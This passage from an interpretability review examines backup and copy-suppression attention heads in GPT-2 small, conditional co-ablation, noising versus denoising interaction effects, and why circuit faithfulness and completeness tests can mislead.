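Rushing and Nanda think that incomplete repair is encouraging for circuit discovery. A search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when repair hides part of their effect. Components near the threshold may still be misclassified. This argument applies to the component that the researcher ablates but not to its backup, which may have almost no measurable effect until something else fails.

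### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed a method to find such backups, called conditional co-ablation or CoAx. The analyst supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. For each remaining component u, CoAx compares the effect of ablating u in the intact model with its effect when S is already ablated:

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u with S ablated) − E(effect of ablating u alone)

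Each effect is a list of changes, one for every token's logit. E measures the size of such a list v as

E(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

averaged over prompts, where pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. A change that shifts all logits equally doesn't count, because it leaves the model's probabilities the same. Changes to very unlikely tokens count for little.

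For the toy networks, we can use the squared change in y as E. If S is A1, ablating A2 has an effect of 0 in the intact COMPENSATING network and 1 after A1 is ablated, so A2 scores 1. An irrelevant component would score 0. In DUPLICATE, A2 also scores 1, so CoAx finds the second copy but can't distinguish a copy from a dormant backup. It also can't identify which component is primary, because if S is A2, A1 scores 1 in COMPENSATING even though A1 produces the whole output of the intact network.

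Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to any score based only on a component's activation, the slope of the output with respect to it, and the effect of ablating it alone. Their example has this output:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q)b]w

Here w is a contribution to the logits that the model needs, and q is 1 while the primary set is intact and 0 once it is ablated. The backup's activation, b, is 1. A second component, n, also has an activation of 1 but is irrelevant because it doesn't appear in the formula.

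1. In the intact model, q = 1, so the factor (1 − q) is 0 and b has no influence. Ablating b changes nothing, and the slope with respect to b is 0. Both are also true of n.
2. Every score built from these three quantities must therefore give b and n the same value.
3. With the primary set ablated, q = 0 and the logits are base + bw. Ablating b now removes w, while ablating n still changes nothing.

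CoAx therefore gives b a positive score and n zero. The proof requires a gate like (1 − q) that blocks the backup's signal in the intact model, and COMPENSATING has no such gate. The slope of y with respect to A2 is 1, so a score based on the slope alone would detect A2, although EAP does not. The proof doesn't cover scores that compare components with each other.

A second result is that the change in u's effect equals the sum of all interactions between u and members of S, including those that involve several members at once. CoAx measures only this total, in which some interactions may cancel others. For 141 candidate heads and three name movers, CoAx takes 283 evaluations, while measuring each pair separately takes 567 and omits interactions among more than two heads.

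### How well CoAx finds backups

Gong and colleagues tested CoAx on GPT-2 small with the three name movers as the primary set. They ranked the other 141 heads and checked whether Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads came near the top. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.603 |
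| GradDrop, the best of the intact-model attribution scores | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |
| How closely the head's activity tracks the name movers' in the intact model | 0.93 |
| How much the head attends to the indirect object in the intact model | 0.96 |

CoAx clearly improves on the scores that treat heads separately. But the last two rows show that a researcher who already knows the name movers, or what they attend to, can find these backups without ablating anything. The proof and the experiment are therefore consistent, but GPT-2 small's backups aren't hidden in the way the proof describes.

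The AUC of 0.941 also suggests a more precise ranking than CoAx produced. Only four of the eight backups were among its top eight heads, and about six were in its top 20. A variant that divides the two effects instead of subtracting them ranked all eight in its top 20.

The labels somewhat favour CoAx, because Wang and colleagues also chose the backups by measuring heads after ablating the name movers. To check this, Gong and colleagues used the intact model alone to build a second list of heads that look like name movers but contribute little. Three of the five heads on this list were also on the original. CoAx recovered the five heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

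CoAx's results depend on the choice of primary set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. Using these trios as the primary set lowered the AUC to about 0.40. A single correct name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three reduced it to 0.74. CoAx can therefore extend a circuit once someone has found part of it and that part is mostly correct.

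Ranking well doesn't prove that a head carries out repair, so Gong and colleagues also ran a freezing test. They ablated the name movers and froze a group of eight heads at their normal outputs so that those heads couldn't respond. If the heads were repairing the loss, the logit difference should fall further. It fell by 0.57 for the documented backups, 0.90 for CoAx's top eight and 0.27 for random heads, although the random result varied widely. GradDrop's top eight included none of the documented backups and still produced a fall of 1.36. A large fall shows that the frozen heads' response mattered, but not that they are backups. Freezing a head that normally opposes the right answer would also cause a fall, because the head couldn't reduce its opposition.

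They then tested whether adding CoAx's heads makes the circuit more complete. Incompleteness here is the gap between how much the full model and the circuit lose when the name movers are ablated. It was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and fell to 0.24 with CoAx's top eight heads added, while adding random heads gave 0.50. The circuit with the documented backups scored 0.30. Heads chosen only for their effect after the name movers' removal reduced incompleteness the most, to 0.18, although that ranking placed only one documented backup in its top eight. A circuit can apparently lose nearly as much as the full model without including most of the documented backups.

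Outside the name movers, the evidence is much weaker. Gong and colleagues tested four groups of heads as primary sets, each with three kinds of prompt, and froze each remaining head to measure how much repair it did. CoAx's ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only +0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. The correlation ranged from +0.03 for duplicate-token heads to +0.20 for name movers. CoAx does better than chance, but its ranking is a weak guide to which heads repair a given loss.

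CoAx was also tested on eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. In every model, removing the four strongest induction heads along with ten heads chosen by CoAx did more damage than removing ten random heads. However, the heads chosen by GradDrop, which uses only the intact model, caused slightly more damage on average than those chosen by CoAx, and removing the next-strongest induction heads caused more in three of the eight models. This test can't distinguish backup heads from heads that were important all along, so it doesn't show that CoAx's advantage on the IOI task extends to larger models.

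### A search that found no backup circuit

Some behaviours may have no backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like a storm. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for this choice in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, each with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

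They then removed each circuit's edges from the graph and searched again. The best circuit in what remained had a faithfulness of at most 0.0004. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best remaining circuit had a faithfulness between 0.016 and 0.056. Ablating those 20 edges in the full model also reduced faithfulness to below 0.06, so the rest of the network did not make up for the loss.

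This is good evidence against a second, separate circuit of similar size. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out redundancy spread over many edges, or a backup that a different search objective would reveal. Their test is also stricter than the one that revealed the backup name movers. Those heads rely on the same earlier heads as the name movers, so removing the IOI circuit all the way back to the input would disable them too. The animacy circuits include one of the highest-scoring connections, from the input to the first MLP layer, and a backup that needed this connection would fail with the main circuit.

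The type of ablation may also matter. Punzo and colleagues replaced activations from a prompt like "inspected" with activations from a prompt like "flooded", which favour the opposite answer. A backup would have to outweigh that opposing signal, whereas the backup name movers only had to replace a missing one. A fairer comparison would be to ablate only the last components in the animacy circuit, using a method that favours neither answer, and then look for heads or MLPs whose effect grows.

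### Whether the repair is real, and whether it matters

Ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce and that it was not trained to handle. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was intentional, but LayerNorm repair turned out to be a side effect of changing the size of the residual stream. They warn that other cases may have similarly uninteresting explanations. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, whose subtitle refers to "the Semblance of Self-Repair", places zero and mean ablations on a common scale that marks which doses fall outside the network's normal range.

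Zero ablation is especially suspect. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. LayerNorm magnified the rest of the residual stream every time they set the head's output to zero, and 91% of the time when they replaced it with the head's output on other text. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding LayerNorm's scale fixed.

The backup name movers pass both checks. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scale, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, and CoAx's AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983 because other heads responded less. With mean ablation or outputs taken from other prompts, the AUC was at least 0.96. The backups also responded to mild interventions, so their response isn't limited to conditions far outside the normal range. Turning the name movers down by a quarter increased the size of the backups' outputs by about 4%, and the increase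 grew steadily to 15% at full ablation.

Later layers also appear to correct earlier ones when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had written. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer would therefore shrink the next layer's correction, which would look like anti-erasure. But Patrawala and colleagues didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

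Another objection is that backups don't belong in a circuit, even if repair is real, because a component that does nothing in the intact model isn't part of the explanation of what that model does. This is right about COMPENSATING, where listing A2 as a cause of the intact network's output would be like blaming Billy's rock for breaking the bottle.

The argument for leaving dormant backups out of a circuit applies less well to GPT-2 small, whose backups contribute 0.57 to the logit difference before any ablation. Rushing and Nanda also found that the backups sometimes move names on general text without ablation. They are dormant mainly on the sentences that researchers use to study them. Even a fully dormant component belongs in an account of what the model would do after an ablation. Completeness measures this behavior, and an auditor who plans to disable a circuit needs to know about it.

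### Why trained networks have backups

Self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups come from dropout, and it may still contribute to them in GPT-2.

Backups are puzzling in models trained without dropout, because they seem to waste parameters on protecting against a failure that never happens in use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that weight updates occasionally break a component during training. A network that could tolerate these breakages would have an advantage during training, even if the backups served no purpose afterwards. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture.

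Rushing and Nanda favour an explanation in which backups can arise without being selected for. Their iterative inference hypothesis holds that each layer refines the answer represented in the residual stream. Under this hypothesis, an early component writes a signal that a name needs to be moved, and several later heads can move it. The first head to respond moves the name and writes a signal that this has been done, which keeps the other heads inactive. If an experimenter ablates that head, the original signal remains in the stream and a later head responds to it.

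Two of their experiments support this. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. They also found heads that contribute less if their own output is already in the stream they read, which is consistent with the output signalling that the task is already done. However, previous-token and induction heads didn't seem to have backups, and some circuits need several different heads to act in sequence, which doesn't fit the idea that layers are interchangeable.

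The choice of task may also make components look more redundant than they are. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, but think redundancy is more likely on a narrow subset of the training data. Two heads may do the same thing on IOI sentences and different things elsewhere, which would explain why training keeps both. This explanation fits the varied behaviour of the eight backups and doesn't require dropout or accidents.

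No one has decisively tested any of these explanations. One test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without dropout and compare how much they repair. Another would be to follow one model through training and see when its backups appear. Patrawala and colleagues tracked corrections between adjacent layers this way in OLMo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints. The corrections were absent 5% of the way through pretraining, visible by 21%, and stronger later. Training therefore produces these corrections, but the experiment doesn't show whether backups develop the same way.

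Researchers have measured self-repair directly in Chinchilla 7B and Llama-7B, so it isn't confined to very small models. The evidence for newer models is less direct, consisting mainly of the corrections between adjacent layers and the damage from removing groups of induction heads. Neither shows a dormant component taking over. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that structurally different circuits for a copying task were interchangeable in five Pythia models. They attribute this partly to redundant or compensatory pathways, but their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

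## Opposing components and the interaction effects hidden in a patch

Some of the heads that repaired GPT-2 small's output did so by suppressing the right answer less. The main ones are the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero). They lower the correct name's logit on the IOI task, so a search that keeps only helpful components will discard them.

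### Heads that suppress copying

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found a more specific role. Take the prompt "All's fair in love and":

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, in this case "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
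3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The same thing happens on IOI sentences. The name movers predict "Mary", and L10H7 suppresses that prediction because "Mary" appears earlier in the sentence. The head works against the right answer here only because that answer is a repeated word. On ordinary text, it reduces the model's loss on average.

To measure how much of L10H7's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output, measured by KL divergence. The figure is 82% for the average effect on loss, but only 45% for the total absolute change across tokens. They also found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium, and weaker ones in Pythia models trained without dropout.

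Copy suppression can produce self-repair without another component taking over the ablated heads' role. If an experimenter ablates the name movers, nothing predicts "Mary" as strongly, so the negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on the IOI task to these two heads. L11H10 also compensates for the loss of L10H7. L10H7 normally leaves less for L11H10 to suppress, so ablating L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more.

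Nobody knows why training produces these heads. Removing L10H7's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, which fits the hedging idea, but McDougall and colleagues warn that this may be a side effect.

### Why ACDC missed them

If ACDC uses the logit difference as its score, cutting off a negative head improves the score, so the algorithm deletes the edge however low the threshold τ is. Conmy and colleagues did not find the negative name movers at any threshold when they used this score. Maximising the logit difference can also produce circuits that score higher than the full model. Some reached a logit difference above 15, while the full model scored 4.11 on the same task.

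KL divergence penalises any departure from the full model's predictions, including an improvement on the task. Even so, ACDC's main run with KL divergence, at τ = 0.0575, kept nine heads, all from the documented circuit and none negative. The negative heads appeared in a run at τ = 0.00398, which kept 443 of 32,923 edges and included many heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented. Some of those heads may matter, since the documented circuit is incomplete, but a researcher who didn't already know about the negative heads could not have distinguished them from the other heads.

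One remedy Conmy and colleagues tried was to keep any edge whose deletion changed the logit difference in either direction, but this recovered the IOI circuit even less well than using the ordinary logit difference. They also tried to match the full model's logit difference instead of maximising it. In one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0. Whenever it was above the model's, the search discarded components it would otherwise have kept, so the result depended heavily on the order in which components were tested.

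### Four runs of the model

The sign of an effect is only part of the difficulty, because the same head can have very different effects under noising and denoising. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace the difference to a term that every noising experiment includes. Write Y(i, m) for the output score when the prompt is i and the component's activation comes from prompt m, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. There are four possible runs: Y(1, 1) and Y(0, 0) are ordinary runs, Y(1, 0) is noising and Y(0, 1) is denoising. They give three quantities:

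- **Natural indirect effect**, measured by noising: NIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)
- **Pure indirect effect**, measured by denoising: PIE = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)
- **Interaction effect**, the difference between them: INT = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction effect is how much the component's contribution changes when the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one. The table applies this decomposition to A1 in the two toy networks and in a third, AND, where A1 = x, A2 = x and y = A1 × A2.

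| | DUPLICATE | COMPENSATING | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y(1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y(0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y(0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **NIE** (noising) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **PIE** (denoising) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **INT** | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Redundancy produces a negative interaction, and mutual dependence produces a positive one. COMPENSATING has no interaction, although ablating A1 has no effect there either.

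"Pure" means that the effect travels only through the component, while everything that goes around it stays at its corrupted value. The word doesn't imply that denoising is the correct measurement. The terminology isn't settled either. Judea Pearl used "natural indirect effect," a concept he introduced, for the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues, following the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, call pure.

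### The bypass and the curvature bound

In a transformer, the residual stream always carries some information around the component being patched. If h is an attention head's output and r is everything else in the residual stream at that point, including the outputs of the other heads in its layer, later layers receive r + h. Noising changes h and leaves r clean. Any later nonlinear step then acts on the sum of the noised h and the clean r, and its result can't always be divided into a part due to h and a part due to r.

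Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream at this point into the output score. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in the bypass. The four runs evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, and therefore |INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

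where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. For example, let Ψ(z) = z², start from z = 0, and let the component add 1 and the bypass add 2. The four runs give 9 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 4. The second derivative of z² is 2, and 1 × 2 × 2 is also 4.

The interaction is therefore small if either the component or the bypass barely changes between the prompts, or if the later layers are close to linear over that range. COMPENSATING has no interaction because it is linear.

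Vaidyanathan and colleagues found results consistent with this when they ranked GPT-2 small's heads by noising effect and by denoising effect on several tasks. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for a grammatical agreement task whose prompts differ by one word, and 0.919 for IOI prompts with the two names swapped. It fell to 0.509 when the corrupted IOI prompt used different names and repeated none of them. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for the same comparison was 0.15.

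Choosing similar prompts can hide induction heads, though. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, and all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by noising effect. The corruption that exposes these heads also produces large interactions.

### A name mover that almost disappears

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, using corrupted prompts with different names and no repetition. L9H9, one of the three name movers, has the largest pure effect of any head. Inserting its clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575. Replacing its output in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294:

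2.575 (pure) − 2.281 (interaction) = 0.294 (measured by noising)

Noising therefore shows about a ninth of the effect that denoising shows. For another name mover, L9H6, the interaction (−1.558) is larger in magnitude than the pure effect (+1.085), so the noising effect is −0.473. An experimenter who relied on noising would conclude that this name mover harms the task.

The two rankings make different errors. The documented circuit has 26 heads, so a search that kept the top 26 would ideally return exactly those.

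| Heads | Rank by noising | Rank by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover L9H9 | 12 | 1 |
| Name mover L9H6 | 142 | 2 |
| Name mover L10H0 | 10 | 3 |
| Four backups that behave like name movers | 15 to 128 | 4 to 12 |
| S-inhibition heads | 1 to 6 | 7 to 133 |
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 2 to 26 | 19 to 139 |
| Negative name movers | 143 and 144 | 143 and 144 |

Noising underrates heads whose function other heads can take over, while denoising underrates heads that detect the repeated name. Denoising does this because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name, and the signal from these heads has no effect without the other heads that use it. The 26 heads ranked highest by noising include 19 of the circuit's heads, and the 26 ranked highest by denoising include 14.

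Together, the two lists cover 23 heads. Both miss the two negative name movers and L11H2, a documented backup head that hurts performance in the intact model. These three are missing only because the rankings put harmful heads at the bottom. In absolute value, L10H7's noising effect of −1.249 is the largest of any head, slightly larger than the top-ranked S-inhibition head's +1.214.

These are averages over prompts, and the effects vary widely from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect is larger than its average.

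### Ablating more heads can do less damage

Interactions also arise between components that an experimenter ablates together. If A and B are two heads or two groups of heads, then

effect of ablating both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + cross-interaction

A positive cross-interaction means that A matters more once B is gone, as with backups, and a negative one means that A matters less. For larger sets of components, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect equals the sum of the individual effects plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. The individual scores therefore aren't enough to predict the effect of ablating several components together.

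They demonstrate this on the IOI circuit by replacing head outputs with those from the corrupted prompts:

- Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75.
- Ablating the other 118 heads lowers it by 1.44.
- Ablating all 144 heads lowers it by 3.68.

Ablating every head lowers the logit difference by less than ablating the circuit alone, and this holds for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. If the effects added up, ablating every head would lower it by 6.19, but the cross-interaction is −2.52. Removing the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone, because those heads then push the output towards the wrong name.

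If the intact model's logit difference is about 3.56, as on Wang and colleagues' prompts, ablating the circuit lowers it to about −1.2, so the model favours the wrong name. Ablating every head instead brings it close to zero, so the model has no preference. The drop in task performance is therefore a poor guide to how much of the mechanism an ablation has removed.

Removing smaller groups of heads shows what the negative heads depend on. Without L8H6, an S-inhibition head, each negative name mover does roughly half as much harm. Without the name movers, L10H7 switches from harming the task to helping it, with an effect of +0.27. Copy suppression predicts at least a reduction in harm, because L10H7 has much less of a prediction to suppress.

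The later-year task has interactions too. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. Each MLP partly compensates when the other is ablated, so their separate scores understate their combined effect.

### Which backups actually back up

The same method gives an unexpected result for the backup name movers. Three of the four that behave like name movers in the intact model don't become more important when the name movers are removed.

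| Backup head | Behaviour in the intact model | Noising effect | Change once the name movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | +0.113 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | +0.110 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | +0.177 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | +0.052 | +0.260 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | +0.045 | +0.066 |
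| L9H7 | Attends to the subject's second mention | +0.336 | +0.028 |
| L11H2 | Attends to the subject's first mention | −0.359 | +0.596 |

The largest change comes from L11H2, which harms the task in the intact model and helps it afterwards. Its interaction effect is almost zero (+0.002), while L10H10, whose effect doesn't grow, has an interaction effect of −0.368. A negative interaction therefore shows that the head matters less when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, but it doesn't identify a backup or show which other heads are responsible.

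This seems to conflict with the results for CoAx, one variant of which placed all eight documented backups in its top 20. But the two studies agree better on averages than on individual heads. Gong and colleagues also measured effects on the logit difference, and found that removing the name movers raised the average for the eight backups from 0.046 to 0.102. The figures in the table average 0.056 before removal and 0.188 after. More than half of that increase comes from L11H2, so the average can rise even when the effects of three heads don't change.

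The protocols differ in several ways that could explain the rest.

CoAx scores changes in the whole output distribution, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues use only the logit difference. For every documented backup, less than 1% of the effect CoAx measures lies along the direction that separates the two names. A head could therefore score well on CoAx while its effect on the logit difference hardly changed.

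The difference between direct and total effects seems more important. Gong and colleagues found that ranking heads by growth in their direct effect recovers the eight backups with an AUC of 0.971, better than CoAx. Wang and colleagues chose those backups by a similar method. Noising instead measures the total effect. If a backup writes "Mary" more strongly, L11H10 may suppress "Mary" more, and the total effect may not change. The backups probably also cover for one another when ablated one at a time.

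CoAx sets the name movers' outputs to zero by default, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace them with outputs from a prompt with other names. Those replacement outputs may still carry some of the signal that keeps backups inactive. But CoAx's ranking held up when outputs from other IOI prompts were used instead of zeros, so the type of ablation probably isn't the main explanation.

The architecture explains much of the result for L9H0. Two of the name movers are in its own layer and the third is in the layer above, so ablating them can't change L9H0's input or output. Its influence could grow only if later components responded differently to the same output. The same applies to L9H7.

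The dispute is therefore mostly about what "backup" means. There is good evidence that the eight heads collectively carry out repair, but it doesn't show that each of them takes over from the name movers. Measuring each head's direct and total effects under the same ablation would show how much of the disagreement goes beyond the definition.

### Cancellation and ordinary non-additivity

An interaction effect isn't in itself a failure of causal faithfulness. Any nonlinear network has components whose effects depend on context, and most of those effects remain visible. Among the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, only L9H0 and L11H9 have an average noising effect smaller than 0.05. Ten heads fall below that level under denoising, but mainly because there is no repeated name for them to act on, not because opposing paths cancel.

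Conversely, cancellation doesn't need an interaction, as COMPENSATING shows. Noising and denoising agree there, but both are misleading. A researcher who finds no interaction can therefore conclude that the two measurements match, but not that the component is irrelevant.

Cross-interactions are no better as a test for redundancy, because components that work in sequence can also produce negative ones. Suppose A passes a signal to B, and B passes it to the output. Ablating either one reduces the output by 1, and so does ablating both, which gives a cross-interaction of −1 even if every step is linear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative cross-interactions in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. These heads work in sequence, so one would expect this result even without redundancy.

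The name movers come closest to a real violation. L9H9's measured effect is small because other components offset most of it, and copy suppression may be one way this happens. In the clean run, the negative heads can attend to "Mary" earlier in the prompt and suppress what L9H9 writes. In the corrupted run, "Mary" doesn't appear in the prompt, so they suppress L9H9's output less. If this is right, part of the interaction comes from cancelling pathways that are active only on the clean prompt. Backups and LayerNorm rescaling presumably contribute too, but nobody has measured how much of the −2.281 comes from each.

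Most of the evidence from the IOI circuit therefore concerns ordinary non-additivity, which distorts the ranking of the heads and sometimes the sign of their effects. Near-cancellation affects fewer heads, but these include two of the three that write the answer.

### Benchmarks without interactions

Researchers often test circuit discovery on networks whose circuits they already know, such as those built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked all 129 Tracr programs in the repository of InterpBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In 99 of them, the interaction effect was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

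This is because Tracr gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one variable therefore affects only the operations that use it. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations combines it with another variable that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts.

A good score on these compiled networks is weak evidence of how a search will handle the interactions in a trained model. With zero ablation, ACDC perfectly recovered the circuits of both Tracr programs that Conmy and colleagues tested, but its AUC on the IOI task was 0.54, barely better than guessing. ACDC did badly on the same two programs when it used corrupted activations, so compiled networks aren't always easy. But in most of them, noising and denoising give the same result for every component, so the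 benchmark can't show whether a search would confuse the two.

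## Why an incomplete circuit can pass its evaluation

Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it, so the test can't show what the omitted parts would have done. A circuit containing only A1 therefore gets a perfect score in the DUPLICATE network, even though it leaves out a working copy.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) distinguishes four tests, which differ in whether the experimenter starts from the clean or the corrupted prompt and whether they change the circuit or the rest of the model. The table applies these tests to a proposed circuit containing only A1, with x = 1 as the clean input and x = 0 as the corrupted one. Bold marks the results that a complete circuit would not give.

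| Start from | Change | A complete circuit should give | DUPLICATE | COMPENSATING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the rest (A2) | y = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit (A1) | y = 1 | 1 | **0** |
| Clean | Ablate the circuit (A1) | y = 0 | **1** | **1** |
| Corrupted | Restore the rest (A2) | y = 0 | **1** | 0 |

Miller and colleagues compare the methods of seven earlier circuit studies. Four studies ablate the rest of the model and three restore the circuit, so the A1 circuit in DUPLICATE would pass the main test in all seven. Only ablating the circuit itself reveals the omission in both networks.

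### Testing completeness

The completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues extends this idea by requiring the circuit C and the full model to respond alike when the experimenter ablates any subset K of C in both. For a given K, the incompleteness score is the absolute difference between the circuit's score and the model's score after the ablation.

Chen and colleagues use a test that takes less compute. They remove the whole circuit from the model, which is the special case where K is all of C. This test works in DUPLICATE, but it can miss a backup that shares an early step with the circuit. Suppose we add a component P that copies x, and A1 and A2 both read from P instead of x. The proposed circuit is P and A1. Removing both also deprives A2 of its input, so y falls to 0 and the circuit looks complete. Of the circuit's four subsets, only K = {A1} exposes the backup A2.

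Some current work stops at the removal test. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained a single pruning policy by reinforcement learning to find circuits in GPT-2 small, and validated the circuits in three ways. Each circuit had to contain the components earlier researchers had identified, removing it had to make the behaviour collapse, and random circuits of the same size had to fail. For a task about gendered pronouns, the circuit had a circuit faithfulness of 0.997 and contained all seven known components, and removing it eliminated the behaviour. These checks are useful, but a circuit that included P and A1 and omitted A2 could pass all three.

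The size of the drop after removal is also hard to interpret. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) were surprised to find that patching the whole of GPT-2 small with activations from corrupted prompts did less damage than patching only the IOI circuit. The same happened with the circuit for predicting a later year. The pattern disappeared under zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit by, because artefacts of the test data can affect how much damage is measured.

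### Why sampling subsets is unreliable

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled from them in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They took each class of heads as a subset, such as all the name movers.
- They ran a greedy search ten times, building up K one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible.

The random subsets and the classes gave only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search, however, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The same circuit looks good by the ordinary measure because its score is within 0.46 of the full model's.

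Random sampling easily misses a gap that depends on a particular combination of heads. If the gap appears only when K contains seven specific heads, one random subset in 128 will show it, and ten draws will miss it about 92% of the time. Even the greedy search may not find the largest gap. Failing to find a large gap is therefore only weak evidence that a circuit is complete, although finding one proves that it is incomplete.

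The greedy search found subsets that mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't explain most of these subsets. A researcher who plans one particular intervention can reasonably ignore such odd collections, because only the gap for that K matters, as when Gong and colleagues scored circuits by ablating the name movers. The incompleteness score is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether the missing components help or hinder the task.

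Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit with no backup or negative name movers. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, which made it more faithful than the fuller circuit. Ablating random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, because the model kept working after ablations that disabled the circuit. Sampling can therefore catch large omissions. But the greedy search found similarly large gaps between each of the two circuits and the model, so adding the known backups did not make the circuit complete.

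### How the method of ablation changes the score

Even as a measure of how well a circuit works alone, circuit faithfulness depends on the experimenter's choices. Miller and colleagues list six:

1. how finely to divide the model;
2. whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
3. what value to insert;
4. which token positions to ablate;
5. whether to destroy or restore the signal;
6. whether to act on the circuit or on the rest of the model.

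No two of the seven studies they compare make all of these choices the same way. When they varied the choices for published circuits, including the IOI circuit, apparently minor changes often altered the scores substantially. They conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation used to test it.

For ablation in the IOI experiments, Wang and colleagues used average activations from sentences with three different names. Averages over IOI sentences would have preserved anything common to all of them, including the fact that one name is repeated. A circuit could then have left out the heads that detect the repetition and still scored well, because the ablated components would have supplied that information.

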